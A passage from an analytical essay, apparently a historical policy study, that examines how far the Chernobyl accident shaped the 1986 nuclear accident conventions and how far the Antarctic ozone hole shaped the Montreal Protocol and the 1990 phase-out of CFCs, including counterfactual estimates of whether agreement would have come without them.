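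The evidence about motives is weaker. The GAO did its research after the accident, spoke mainly to American and international officials, and did not name the governments that had refused. At the treaty talks in 1986, the American expert also said that the international community had not been ready until the previous few months, but he had an interest in presenting his government as far-sighted.

It is also unclear what the United States had proposed. The GAO describes a convention on emergency response, but the American expert linked the 1981 proposal to both notification and assistance. If it covered only assistance, its failure does not directly show that states would have refused a duty to report accidents. That duty mattered more for Western Europe, and it would have been of little use there unless the Soviet Union had joined.

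Clayton (1987), in *The International Atomic Energy Agency*, thought that the Soviet Union might have accepted mandatory rules on sharing information without a major accident. The country had supported the 1979 convention on protecting nuclear material. An agreement opening some of its civilian nuclear installations to IAEA inspectors came into force in June 1985, and the inspectors made their first visit that August.

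These are real signs of cooperation, but they concern keeping nuclear material out of the wrong hands, which the Soviet government wanted for its own reasons. Reporting its own accidents would have embarrassed it. Soviet representatives attended expert meetings on the guidelines in 1982 and 1984, but an IAEA official told the GAO that they had not actively helped to draft either set. When the accident happened, the Soviet government did not follow the guidelines on notification.

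A better argument for Clayton's conclusion is that Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, soon made the government much more open. Even without Chernobyl, he might have accepted a duty to report accidents by about 1990. However, Gorbachev later said that Chernobyl had done a great deal to open up Soviet society, so without the accident the openness of the late 1980s might have come later.

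### Five months from accident to treaty

Australia proposed negotiations on both subjects in early May, and West Germany called for special sessions of the IAEA's Board and General Conference. In a speech on 14 May, Gorbachev suggested an international regime for the safe development of nuclear power. On 21 May, 25 days after the accident, the Board decided to convene government experts to draft two agreements that would incorporate the guidelines.

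The IAEA's staff prepared working drafts. Experts from 62 states, according to the agency's list, met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and approved both texts by consensus. The General Conference adopted them on 26 September.

The notification convention entered into force quickly, on 27 October, because it needed the consent of only three states. According to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), three gave it on the first day. The agency had 113 members, so the date is poor evidence of how much the accident had changed their minds. The number of signatures is better evidence, and Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the United Nations General Assembly that autumn that some 60 states had signed. The assistance convention entered into force in February 1987.

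The accident made it much harder to argue that voluntary guidelines were enough, which had been one of the reasons for refusing a convention. Everyone had known since early May that fallout could cross many borders, and that a government had ignored guidelines its own representatives had helped to discuss. New knowledge about reactors cannot have persuaded the experts, because they finished their drafts ten days before Soviet scientists explained the accident's causes at a conference in Vienna.

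Public opinion probably mattered as well. The American expert said many national leaders had called for the conventions and the public urgently wanted them. Italy's expert warned his government would struggle to keep developing nuclear power without public support. Governments with nuclear industries therefore had a reason to sign that had little to do with the merits of the text. The experts were speaking on the record, so their statements do not show which motive was stronger.

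### What the conventions changed

The guidelines and the conventions are similar enough to compare clause by clause.

| Subject | Guidelines of 1984 and 1985 | Conventions of 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Recommendations, mainly for agreements between neighbours | Duties for every state that joins |
| Accidents to report | Releases that may cross a border and could be of "radiological safety significance" | Almost the same wording, plus a list of the facilities and activities covered |
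| Practical trigger | Notify when authorities outside the plant receive an alert and its emergency planning zone crosses the border | None |
| Whom to notify | Neighbouring states | The IAEA and any state that may be affected |
| What to report | The facility, time, nature of the accident, release, weather, measurements and protective measures | The same, plus the cause and the predicted behaviour of the release |
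| Planning in advance | Shared plans, joint exercises and compatible protective measures | Contact points, with further arrangements optional |
| Duty to assist | None | None, but states must answer requests promptly and tell the IAEA what help they could offer |
| Cost of assistance | The requesting state normally pays | The helper may charge or offer help free, with regard to the needs of poorer countries |
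| Claims against helpers | The requesting state deals with them | The same, but states may opt out |
| Disputes | Negotiation, then arbitration | Negotiation, then arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but states may opt out |

Most of the substance came from the guidelines, as the Board had instructed. The main additions were legal force, worldwide coverage and a central role for the IAEA, which must pass on the warnings it receives.

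Delegates disagreed about how much the conventions' legal force added. Sweden's expert said that states would be accepting binding obligations of a kind no multilateral agreement had contained before. Australia's expert thought the conventions merely built on existing principles of international law, including a customary duty to warn other countries. If that was right, the Soviet Union already had such a duty in April 1986 and did not carry it out, so a written duty might not have changed its behaviour either.

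The conventions were also weaker than the guidelines in some respects. Argentina's expert complained that the drafters had dropped the recommendations on reportable events and joint planning. Iran proposed that the text at least mention advance planning, but the American expert objected, according to Iran's expert. The dropped recommendation on reportable events would not have helped most of the countries that Chernobyl affected, because emergency planning zones cover only the area around a plant, and Sweden, for example, is about a thousand kilometres from Chernobyl. It would have been useful for the many plants close to a border.

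The notification convention's most important gap is that it does not define "radiological safety significance". Italy's expert objected that a state with an accident could decide for itself whether radiation would reach another country and whether it would matter there. Italy, Austria and Switzerland proposed also requiring states to report any accident that made them take emergency measures to protect their own people. Some experts replied that the proposal went beyond their mandate. The United States opposed a numerical threshold, saying it would require almost instant calculations from poor data. It also thought a definition could discourage prompt reporting.

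The rejected proposal would have required Soviet authorities to notify other states once they evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat on the afternoon of 27 April, more than a day before they announced the accident. Under the adopted text, a government could argue, at least for the first day or two, that it did not expect a significant release to reach other countries. France and Italy worried that the same delay could happen again.

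The longest argument was over whether the convention should cover accidents involving nuclear weapons. Most delegations wanted it to cover every accident with effects across a border, and seven countries, including France, India and Japan, proposed a text that would do so. The United States objected on grounds of national security and argued that weapons accidents were too small a hazard to need detailed rules. India's expert replied that if such accidents were so unlikely, the nuclear powers would have almost nothing to report.

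Until the day before the talks ended, the American expert had instructions to oppose any reference to weapons, explicit or implicit. He then accepted an extra article under which states "may notify" other kinds of accident. All five nuclear-weapon states of the time promised to report these accidents too. The binding part covers accidents at military reactors, including those on ships and submarines, but not accidents involving weapons or weapons tests.

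A slower negotiation would probably not have filled these gaps. The Philippine delegate did complain, in the IAEA's *Record of the Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1987), that governments had not had time to study the texts properly, and called the speed apparently unprecedented in treaty-making. But the experts had discussed both the threshold and the weapons at length, and the objections to covering them were deliberate. States have never amended the convention to fill either gap.

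### Safety standards and inspections

Austria, Finland and West Germany wanted mandatory safety standards for nuclear power plants, with inspections to check compliance. Such rules might have prevented accidents, whereas the two conventions apply only once an accident has happened. The three countries appealed to the same governments, in the same agency and after the same accident, but they failed. In November 1986 more than 170 experts from 48 countries concluded that mandatory international safety rules were unnecessary.

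By 1986 the IAEA already had 60 codes and guides on subjects such as plant siting, design and operation. But they were advice, written to help developing countries start nuclear programmes, and nobody had chosen which rules should become binding. In a 1983 survey, only nine governments reported that they had officially endorsed the standards or used them as a regulatory requirement. Much of the groundwork had therefore been done, but the standards were less ready than the guidelines on notification and assistance.

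The larger differences were in cost and opposition. The IAEA was spending $38 million a year on inspections to check that countries did not divert nuclear material to weapons. The State Department expected safety inspections to cost more, because inspectors would need expertise in many types of reactor. By comparison, governments approved an extra $2.3 million for the agency's whole nuclear safety programme in 1987. American officials also feared that states would settle on the lowest standard that everyone could accept. The US ambassador to the agency called safety regulation a jealously guarded national prerogative.

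The United States had wanted a convention on accidents for years but resisted one on safety standards, so its general attitude to treaties cannot explain the different results. Chernobyl overcame the reluctance of governments that had little to lose by agreeing, but not the opposition of those that would have had to open their plants to foreign inspectors. The comparison cannot show whether cost or sovereignty mattered more, because the same governments raised both objections.

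Calls for a duty to compensate other countries for the damage were no more successful. Austria, Luxembourg, Panama and the Philippines asked for rules on liability or compensation. In March 1987 the agency's committee on the subject chose the more modest task of linking two existing conventions on the liability of plant operators, and states adopted a protocol to do this in 1988. The committee regarded a global convention on state liability as a longer-term possibility.

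### From the Convention on Nuclear Safety to Fukushima

States adopted a binding agreement on safety, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in June 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. A delegate at the IAEA's General Conference had looked forward to a framework convention on the subject in 1991. The Soviet Union broke up that December, and Western governments became increasingly worried about the Soviet-designed reactors that its successors and former allies were still running. The convention needed 22 ratifications to enter into force, including 17 from countries where at least one reactor had operated, and it reached that number in 1996.

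The convention requires each party to have a nuclear regulator, license its plants, assess their safety and prepare for emergencies. Governments report on their own performance, and the other parties review the reports at regular meetings. The convention provides for no inspections and does not make the IAEA's detailed standards binding. Its requirements are much more general than the rules Austria, Finland and West Germany had wanted in 1986.

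Chernobyl probably contributed to this agreement, since it showed how dangerous a Soviet-designed reactor could be. But the Soviet Union had collapsed by 1994, which makes it hard to separate the accident's influence from that of the collapse. Someone who thinks that disasters only set the date of agreements could fairly cite the convention as a case of governments agreeing on a difficult subject without a new disaster.

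On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. States already had a treaty on nuclear safety and a procedure for amending it. The IAEA's members agreed an action plan within six months, but its measures were voluntary.

Switzerland proposed an amendment to the convention. It would have required countries to design new plants to prevent accidents and long-term contamination outside the site, and to use the same objective as a guide when upgrading old ones. In 2014 the parties voted to send the proposal to a diplomatic conference, which met in February 2015. The United States and Russia were among the amendment's opponents, and the conference could not agree on it. The conference instead adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which contains similar principles but is not binding.

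Thus neither of the two worst accidents in the history of nuclear power produced detailed, binding safety standards. This counts against the idea that a large enough disaster will overcome any opposition. The two accidents are not independent tests, though, because some of the same governments raised similar objections both times. Fukushima is also weak evidence about the value of preparation, since Switzerland wrote its amendment after the accident and the decisive conference met almost four years later. A draft ready in March 2011 might have done better, although upgrading old reactors would have been just as expensive.

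### Whether the Cold War had blocked the conventions

Chatham House claimed in 2026 that Cold War tensions had blocked the conventions before Chernobyl. If so, the accident led rival blocs to agree despite those tensions, which would be a larger effect than changing the minds of governments that had simply been content with guidelines.

Sources from the 1980s give other reasons. The GAO cites satisfaction with the guidelines and fears for national jurisdiction, and the American expert said only that the international community had not been ready. Neither mentions East-West tension. The two sides were also cooperating on related subjects. American, Soviet, East German and Hungarian experts or observers took part in the meeting behind the 1985 notification guidelines, and the agreement on inspecting Soviet installations came into force that year.

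This silence is not conclusive, because the GAO did not name the governments that refused. Some may have rejected the proposal because it was American, particularly in the tense early 1980s. Soviet secrecy, also partly a product of the Cold War, was probably a serious obstacle to a useful convention on notification. Chatham House's claim is therefore plausible for the notification convention but has little support for the assistance convention.

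The Cold War better explains what the notification convention left out. The nuclear-weapon states did not want to reveal military information through reports of minor accidents. But China and France both favoured wider coverage, and the strongest recorded resistance came from the United States, so even here the division was not between the two blocs.

### How much the accident changed

The day before the General Conference adopted the conventions, a Colombian delegate called it a moot point whether governments had made the effort only because of Chernobyl.

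The claim that the treaties were coming anyway passes one hoop test, because usable texts existed before the accident. It does badly on another, because governments should have been working on a convention if one was close. The GAO dates the American effort to 1981–84, and nobody is known to have resumed it in the 15 months between the second set of guidelines and the accident. At least two earlier triggers, of the kind Bundy compared to streetcars, had also contributed to guidelines at most. In 1978 a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over Canada and scattered radioactive debris, and the Three Mile Island accident followed a year later.

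By a rough calculation, the chance that states would have adopted a notification convention within ten years without Chernobyl is about 30 per cent. We start by treating yearly chances of adoption of 20, 5 and 1 per cent as equally likely, then adjust for the seven years after Three Mile Island in which states adopted no worldwide convention. The probability of such a delay is 21 per cent at the highest rate, 70 per cent at the middle one and 93 per cent at the lowest, so the delay makes the two lower rates more likely.

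One reason for a higher estimate is that states turned the 1972 recommendations on protecting nuclear material into a convention within seven years, without a comparable disaster. A similar interval would have brought conventions on accidents in the early 1990s. The end of the Cold War would also have helped, whatever part Chernobyl played in it. An accident in Goiânia, Brazil, in September 1987, when a stolen radiotherapy source killed four people, could have prompted a convention on assistance. But it crossed no border and might have had little effect on the governments that were worried about their jurisdiction. Roughly even odds seem reasonable for both conventions, perhaps a little better for the one on assistance.

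So the accident probably made it much more likely that states would reach any agreement within ten years, but only slightly more likely within fifty. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that governments would have refused indefinitely. They had been reluctant, which is easier to overcome than the determined opposition that safety inspections met.

The accident's effect on the date is much clearer. Even with a 20 per cent chance of agreement each year, the average wait would have been five years, and judging by the record, the chance was probably lower. There is no sign that anyone would have started drafting in the summer of 1986 without the accident.

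Chernobyl had less influence on the text. It led states to change "should" to "shall" and to extend arrangements between neighbours to the whole world, both large legal changes. But the duties came mostly from the guidelines, and even after the accident, states did not accept a clear threshold or compulsory reports on weapons accidents. If the same accident had happened in 1980, before the expert groups met, negotiators would have had only the older models for assistance to work from and would probably have needed longer to agree on notification.

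The accident may have affected membership most. Watanabe lists 68 states that had signed or ratified the notification convention by August 1987, and 66 that had done so for the assistance convention. They included the United States, the Soviet Union and the other three nuclear-weapon states of the time. The Vienna Convention on nuclear liability had attracted far fewer states since 1963. Not all of the 68 had ratified by then, but the Soviet Union ratified both accident conventions in December 1986, and the United States followed in 1988.

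The terms made joining easy because states could opt out of parts of the assistance convention, as China, France, Ireland and others did. In August 1986 Luxembourg's expert warned that his government was unlikely to sign that convention, because it would let a country that caused an accident charge its victims for help. A year later Luxembourg was listed for the notification convention but not for the assistance convention.

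## The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

Governments gave up very little when they adopted the Chernobyl conventions. A year later, in the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to halve their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam and spray cans. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985, and many accounts treat the Protocol as the response. In the late 1980s, Time magazine reported that countries had met in Montreal as a result of the hole. *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, from the Canadian policy institute IISD, also describes the discovery as a spur to the agreement.

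Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, disagreed. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), he told the US Senate that during the talks most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly, because it did not fit their models and might have had a natural cause. On his account, governments acted on a theory about future damage.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. Most of it is in the stratosphere, more than about 12 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer and damage crops. CFCs are so stable that they survive in the lower atmosphere and slowly drift up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, which leaves ordinary oxygen, and further reactions free the chlorine to destroy more ozone.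 Estimates of how many ozone molecules one chlorine atom can destroy range from 10,000 to 100,000.

Scientists had expected a slow thinning of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent over a century. Over Antarctica, they found that ozone levels in September and October were already about 40 per cent lower than in the 1960s. Their models had left out reactions that take place on ice. During the polar winter, a ring of winds isolates the air above Antarctica, and the stratosphere there becomes cold enough for ice clouds to form. Reactions on the ice turn chlorine compounds into forms that destroy ozone quickly once the sun returns in September. According to Benedick, chlorine over Antarctica had tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion without any visible effect, and ozone began to collapse only after chlorine passed 2 parts per billion.

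### From a hypothesis to a phase-out

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, publish the hypothesis that CFCs destroy ozone |
| Late 1970s | The United States and several other countries ban CFCs in most spray cans |
| March 1985 | States adopt the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which sets no limits on CFCs |
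| May 1985 | The British Antarctic Survey reports the hole |
| September 1986 | DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, supports an international limit |
| Late 1986 | Negotiations on a protocol begin |
| 16 September 1987 | States adopt the Montreal Protocol |
| About two weeks later | Scientists on an Antarctic expedition announce results that link the hole to chlorine |
| March 1988 | An international panel concludes that CFCs cause the hole, and DuPont decides to stop making them |
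| June 1990 | States meeting in London agree to phase out CFCs by 2000 |

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) report in *There's Money in the Air* that US manufacturers lost about a fifth of the global market because of the American ban on CFCs in spray cans, while European companies went on selling CFCs for that use. American producers therefore had a reason to prefer worldwide rules to more national ones.

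In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending its rules to other uses of CFCs, but the case for doing so soon looked weaker. By 1983 the National Academy of Sciences had cut its forecast of eventual ozone loss from 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent. President Reagan's administration also had little enthusiasm for new regulation.

In the talks that led to the Vienna Convention, the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted other states to restrict spray cans as well. The European Community, whose companies had plenty of spare production capacity, preferred a cap on capacity. Governments could not agree on controls, so they settled for a convention on research and monitoring. They also passed a resolution that allowed the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) to start negotiations on a protocol (Burgess 2015, *Benchmarks*).

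The day before the British paper appeared, an agreement to limit CFCs was therefore only partly ripe. Governments had a body to negotiate in, but they had rival proposals and no agreed draft. An international assessment of the science was under way, though recent forecasts had been reassuring. Manufacturers could easily replace CFCs in spray cans, but not yet in refrigerators. The European Community firmly opposed an agreement and was large enough to make one pointless without it. But governments had already planned to negotiate binding controls, which they had not done for nuclear accidents before Chernobyl.

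### What the negotiators had in front of them

Daniel Albritton, an American government scientist, described what negotiators learned from their scientific advisers, and his description supports Benedick's account. He says in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* that nobody put the hole "on the table as a rationale for the protocol", because scientists had not agreed on its cause. Some thought winds were lifting ozone-poor air from below, and others suspected the solar cycle. When the negotiators met in Montreal, the expedition that would settle the question was still in the field.

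The advisers relied instead on an assessment that American agencies and several international bodies had launched in 1984. About 150 scientists worked on it for more than a year. It was the basis for forecasts of what would happen if CFC emissions kept growing, grew at half the rate, or stayed the same.

In the models, if emissions grew by 3 per cent a year, the world would lose about 10 per cent of its ozone in less than 75 years. If governments froze emissions, the global loss would be no more than about 2 per cent, but it would vary widely by region. It would be 4 per cent at 40 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Madrid and Beijing, and as much as 7 per cent at 60 degrees north, the latitude of Oslo. These losses were well outside the natural range, and the scientists advised that staying within that range would require a substantial cut in emissions.

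The Protocol froze consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and required cuts of 20 per cent by 1994 and 50 per cent by 1999. Negotiators could have arrived at a freeze followed by cuts from these forecasts without knowing about the hole. They settled the size of the final cut by bargaining, and the forecasts do not explain why it was 50 per cent rather than 30 or 80.

They also depended on a rise in CFC emissions that had nothing to do with Antarctica. Emissions had levelled off after the spray-can bans, and for a while the problem seemed to be going away. Around 1983 emissions started to rise again by several per cent a year, as demand grew for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam. Albritton named this as one of the main reasons for the renewed interest in regulation.

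Edward Parson's history of the ozone agreements, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), is closer to Benedick's view than to that of his critics. Parson gives particular weight to formal scientific assessments, in which experts from many countries jointly state what they know. Governments could dismiss a single surprising discovery more easily than a report their own scientists had helped to write. This fits Haas's argument about expert advice, and the assessment began the year before the British data were published.

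Benedick and Albritton were describing their own success, and both had reason to present the Protocol as a victory for careful science over alarm. Their evidence also concerns the arguments that delegates could use officially. Citing the hole would have prompted the reply that its cause was unknown, so we would expect delegates to leave it out of the formal discussion even if it was the reason some governments had sent them.

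### How the hole changed the argument

The political scientist Karen Litfin thought the talks depended on how people framed and interpreted scientific knowledge. *Science backs the politically correct* (India Environment Portal, 1995), a review of her book *Ozone Discourses*, explains that she found it too simple to say that experts agreed and governments listened. In her view, the hole created a sense of crisis that made precaution seem reasonable before anyone could explain the hole.

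Grundmann, in *The role of expertise in governance processes*, accepts that the ozone hole was officially not a topic in Montreal, but argues that it influenced the talks by shifting the burden of proof. Since the 1970s, industry had treated CFCs as harmless until proven otherwise, and had cited the uncertainty of the models as a reason to wait. Critics replied that if a forecast could be wrong by a factor of two, the problem might be twice as bad as predicted. After 1985 they could point to the ozone loss over Antarctica, which none of the models had predicted.

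The word "hole" probably helped too, because it sounds more alarming than the "thinning" people had worried about before. Media coverage rose sharply. In December 1986 Rowland told the *New York Times* that the loss over Antarctica had turned a computer hypothesis into "a current reality and cause for concern".

The public argument in the United States had already become more urgent that spring. Environmental groups called for immediate cuts in CFCs, and one of their lawyers, David Doniger, warned of an emergency that would make Chernobyl look like "a trash fire at the county dump". The head of the EPA, Lee Thomas, said society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the hole was a political trigger, even if not a scientific one.

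The timing of these statements does not show that the hole prompted them. The *New York Times* published a satellite image of the hole in November 1985, but the large scientific assessment came out in 1986, and producers were reporting renewed growth in CFCs over the same period. An official who became alarmed in the spring of 1986 could have been responding to any of these developments.

The United States had also partly shifted the burden of proof long before the hole was discovered. In the 1977 amendments to the Clean Air Act, Congress allowed regulation of CFCs on a "reasonable expectation" of harm, without conclusive proof. Doniger's organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had sued the EPA in 1984 to make it act on its 1980 proposal. The hole should therefore have made the most difference in Europe, where governments were still asking for proof.

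Yet the European Community remained the main opponent of controls throughout the negotiations. Benedick recalled that company executives often served on official delegations, and that his team once found a Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. The Europeans eventually accepted a 50 per cent cut, but by then they had another reason to give way, because members of the US Congress were proposing to restrict imports from countries that did not control CFCs. The evidence for a change of mood is therefore fairly good for the American public but much weaker for the European governments, which most needed persuading.

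### Whether profitable substitutes were ready

Company statements and later histories only partly support the simpler explanation found in many retellings, that DuPont backed the treaty because it had profitable substitutes ready to sell. If that explanation were true, states would probably have adopted the agreement without the ozone hole, because it would have had a powerful backer and an affordable way to comply.

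DuPont looked for alternatives to CFCs after Molina and Rowland published their hypothesis. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts DuPont's spending on this at about $70 million in the second half of the 1970s. The company's scientists identified several candidates, but these were either too toxic or too expensive, and DuPont stopped funding the work in the early 1980s. It revived the programme in 1986, after the discovery of the hole but before states had signed the Protocol.

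*Du Pont*, a Greenpeace case study, takes the more cynical view that the company's strategy had always been to make sure it could control the market for replacements once regulation came. The gap in the company's research counts against this, because a company preparing for regulation all along would have had good reason to keep the programme going.

In September 1986, DuPont said that alternatives could be available in volume in roughly five years given the necessary incentives, which neither the market nor regulators had provided. The company needed the time to test the chemicals for toxicity and build factories, and its customers would have to change their equipment. One alternative, CFC-22, was already in large-scale production. It does much less damage to ozone, but it could not simply replace the main refrigerant in existing machines.

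Six months after states adopted the Protocol, the leading candidate to replace CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioning, a chlorine-free compound called HFC-134a, was still unproven. In the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, from March 1988, DuPont's environmental manager, Joseph Steed, was optimistic about the compound but warned that there were no guarantees. A slight change in such a chemical could make it far more toxic. DuPont's main American rival, Allied-Signal, was testing its own alternatives, and both companies expected the safety tests to take at least five years.

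Producers also expected the substitutes to cost five to ten times as much as the two most common CFCs, and to require factories worth hundreds of millions of dollars. No refrigerator manufacturer would pay that much while its competitors could still buy CFCs. If they all had to switch, the cost would be manageable, because the chemical was a small part of the price of the finished product. For example, if it made up 0.5 per cent of the price of a refrigerator, a tenfold increase would add only 4.5 per cent.

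DuPont had a financial motive to support limits on CFCs. Ordinary CFCs had become a poor business because there were too many factories and prices had not outpaced inflation for more than a decade. The substitutes were harder to make, so there would be fewer competitors and higher margins, but these profits depended on governments restricting CFCs first. The financial motive therefore explains why DuPont might welcome regulation it already expected, but not why regulation had become likely.

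The profits were also uncertain. Electronics companies, which used a CFC to clean circuit boards, switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning the boards. This destroyed the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. In 1990 Congress taxed the windfall profits producers could make from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes.

DuPont's European rivals behaved as if substitutes were not ready. They suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough, and reluctantly accepted only limits that left room for growth. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations. After the Protocol, research on substitutes went faster than the producers had predicted. In 1988 observers did not expect HFC-134a on a commercial scale before 1993, but a year later DuPont said it would start production by the end of 1990, a few months ahead of its British rival ICI.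 The treaty therefore did much to create the affordable means of compliance that people often assume already existed.

### Whether industry or regulation moved first

DuPont announced its support for an international limit a year before states adopted one. It was reacting largely to the threat of American regulation. Maxwell and Briscoe report that in 1986 Steed and the director of the industry's lobbying group thought strict national rules were inevitable unless companies acted first. EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85 per cent cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating. An international limit would probably be milder and would also bind European producers.

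DuPont's change of position was also smaller than many accounts imply. The company called it prudent to limit worldwide emissions but maintained that current levels posed no immediate hazard, and it preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. When the negotiators settled on a 50 per cent cut, DuPont supported the Protocol but still denied that the science justified an immediate reduction.

Grundmann believes that the hole convinced DuPont to support a limit on CFCs. The company's 1986 statement does not mention the hole, and instead cites measurements showing no persistent change in the world's total ozone over 20 years. DuPont said it supported a limit because CFC use was growing again and nobody could specify a safe rate of growth. An internal study that summer had also relied on forecasts of growth. A company that might face lawsuits had good reason not to cite the hole, so the omission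 is only weak evidence that the hole had no influence. But it seems more likely that the hole influenced DuPont indirectly, by making strict American rules more probable.

### If another team had found the hole

The British scientists might easily have missed their discovery or published it later. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017) argued in a RealClimate blog post, *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, that this would have made little difference.

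NASA's software flagged the low ozone readings over Antarctica, and the team that processed the data for October 1983 noticed how many flags there were. They compared the readings with measurements from the South Pole, which showed normal ozone, and so suspected a fault in their satellite. The South Pole figures later turned out to be wrong because the operators had read the wrong channels on the instrument. By December 1984, five months before the British paper, the NASA team was confident enough to submit a summary of its findings for a conference the following August. The popular story that NASA missed the hole because its computers automatically rejected such low readings, which Benedick repeated to the Senate, is wrong.

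The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi had already reported low readings from another Antarctic station in 1984, as Times Higher Education's *'Hole' feels the full force of small cogs* notes. Three groups were so close to the same finding that, even without the British paper, the world would almost certainly have learned of the hole by the end of 1985, a year before negotiations on the Protocol began. Gavin Schmidt thinks the effect on the talks would have been similar, and that seems right. The British paper was replaceable, as Bundy thought attacks in Vietnam were. But all three groups were measuring the same hole, so we can't infer from this what governments would have done if the hole had not existed.

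### If nobody had found a hole before 1987

To imagine the talks without the ozone hole, we should change as little else as possible. Changing the chemistry slightly is better than supposing that the world had used fewer CFCs, because the growth in CFC use was a main reason for holding the talks. If ozone over Antarctica had collapsed only when chlorine reached 3.5 parts per billion, rather than 2, the same emissions would have opened the hole in about 1989.

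In that history, governments would still have agreed the Vienna Convention and its mandate to negotiate a protocol, since they did so before the British paper. The scientific assessment would have given the same forecasts, and CFC emissions would have been rising just as fast. The lawsuit would still have pressured the EPA to regulate, and American producers would still have wanted their European competitors to face the same rules. Negotiations would therefore probably have started at about the same time.

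The negotiations might have gone differently without the public alarm. Some members of the Reagan administration objected to strong controls, and Benedick recalled that they tried to replace him as chief negotiator a few months before the talks ended. With less public attention, they would have had a better chance of succeeding. DuPont would have had less reason to expect strict American rules, and the Europeans could have held out for a limit that allowed some growth.

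The ozone hole probably made the 1987 Protocol stronger and may have brought it forward by a year or two. As a rough judgement, without the hole the chance of some binding limit on CFCs by 1990 would still have been about two in three, but the chance of a 50 per cent cut only about one in three. The evidence does not show that states would otherwise have gone on refusing any limit. The plans to negotiate and the growth in CFCs are well documented, but the hole's effect on the Protocol's opponents is mostly conjecture.

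### The phase-out of 1990

The hole had much more influence on the London amendments. In September 1987, aircraft flying into the hole detected chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine destroys ozone. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, concluded that CFCs and related bromine compounds had caused the hole. It also found that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent since 1969, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. According to the models, there should have been no such loss for at least 20 years.

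Within about a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Its chairman, Richard Heckert, said that the company had acted as soon as it had hard evidence. Maxwell and Briscoe think that DuPont had decided in 1986, when it began to move towards substitutes, and that the new findings only sped up the change. DuPont's executives also knew that regulators would now tighten the timetable, and one of them wanted the company to get the credit for going first. Still, DuPont had been denying that the science justified immediate cuts, and its change of mind that month is hard to explain without the panel's report.

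The evidence from Antarctica also showed why a 50 per cent cut was too small, as a simple calculation makes clear. The National Academies put stratospheric chlorine at 1.2 parts per billion in 1970 and about 3 in 1985, an average rise of 0.12 a year. Natural chlorine accounts for 0.6, so the man-made part in 1985 was about 2.4. If these compounds last for about 100 years, the atmosphere removes about 1 per cent of the man-made part each year, or 0.024. For chlorine to rise by 0.12 a year, emissions must therefore have been adding about 0.144. Halving them would still add 0.072 a year, three times as much as the atmosphere removes, so chlorine would keep rising. Holding it steady would take a cut of about 83 per cent, close to the EPA's figure of 85.

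Holding chlorine steady would not have closed the hole, because the concentration was already well above the 2 parts per billion at which ozone had collapsed. Returning to that level required an almost complete end to emissions. Negotiators using the models in 1987 could regard a 50 per cent cut as a sensible compromise, but after March 1988 anyone who wanted the hole to close had to support a phase-out.

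This time, scientists presented evidence about the hole to the negotiators. In its synthesis of the assessments for the 1990 review, UNEP listed four major findings since the Protocol was signed, the first being that man-made chlorine and bromine were the main cause of the hole. Benedick, who thought the hole had contributed so little to the original agreement, wrote that governments moved rapidly to strengthen the treaty once scientists had proved the connection. The European Community agreed in March 1989 to phase out CFCs by the end of the century.

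The phase-out had other causes besides the hole. The Protocol required members to review its limits in 1990, so they already had a date and a procedure. DuPont's announcement had also suggested that substitutes would be available. In London, representatives of about sixty countries still had to settle a dispute between rich and poor countries, as Gallagher describes. Developing countries consumed less than a fifth of the world's CFCs, but their use was growing fast, and they refused to pay for a problem that others had caused. Industrialised countries agreed to set up a fund for them. Without the fund, the phase-out might have failed, however strong the science was.

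Ozone losses over the northern hemisphere would have alarmed governments even without the hole. But those losses were small and hard to measure, and without the Antarctic expedition, scientists would have needed longer to show that CFCs caused them. States would probably still have phased out CFCs, perhaps five years later than they did.

Chlorine leaves the atmosphere so slowly that stopping emissions five years later would have delayed the recovery by about 27 years. If all emissions had stopped when chlorine was at 3 parts per billion, it would have taken about 54 years to fall to 2. After five more years of emissions at the earlier rate, it would have reached 3.6 and then taken about 76 years to fall to 2.

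## Whether a disaster can settle a dispute that blocks agreement

After Chernobyl, governments turned guidelines that few of them objected to into treaties, but those that opposed binding safety standards continued to oppose them. European governments gave way on CFCs, though the ozone hole may have had little influence on their decision. Neither case clearly shows whether a disaster can end a serious disagreement between governments.

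Four other events are useful comparisons because they differ in how much governments had agreed beforehand. Before the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 and the attacks of 11 September 2001, diplomats had written drafts and knew what they disagreed about. Before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 and the Bhopal gas leak of 1984, they apparently had no draft of a worldwide treaty on the danger involved. The missile crisis was only a near miss, but it alarmed governments at least as much as most disasters do.

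### The test ban on the eve of the missile crisis

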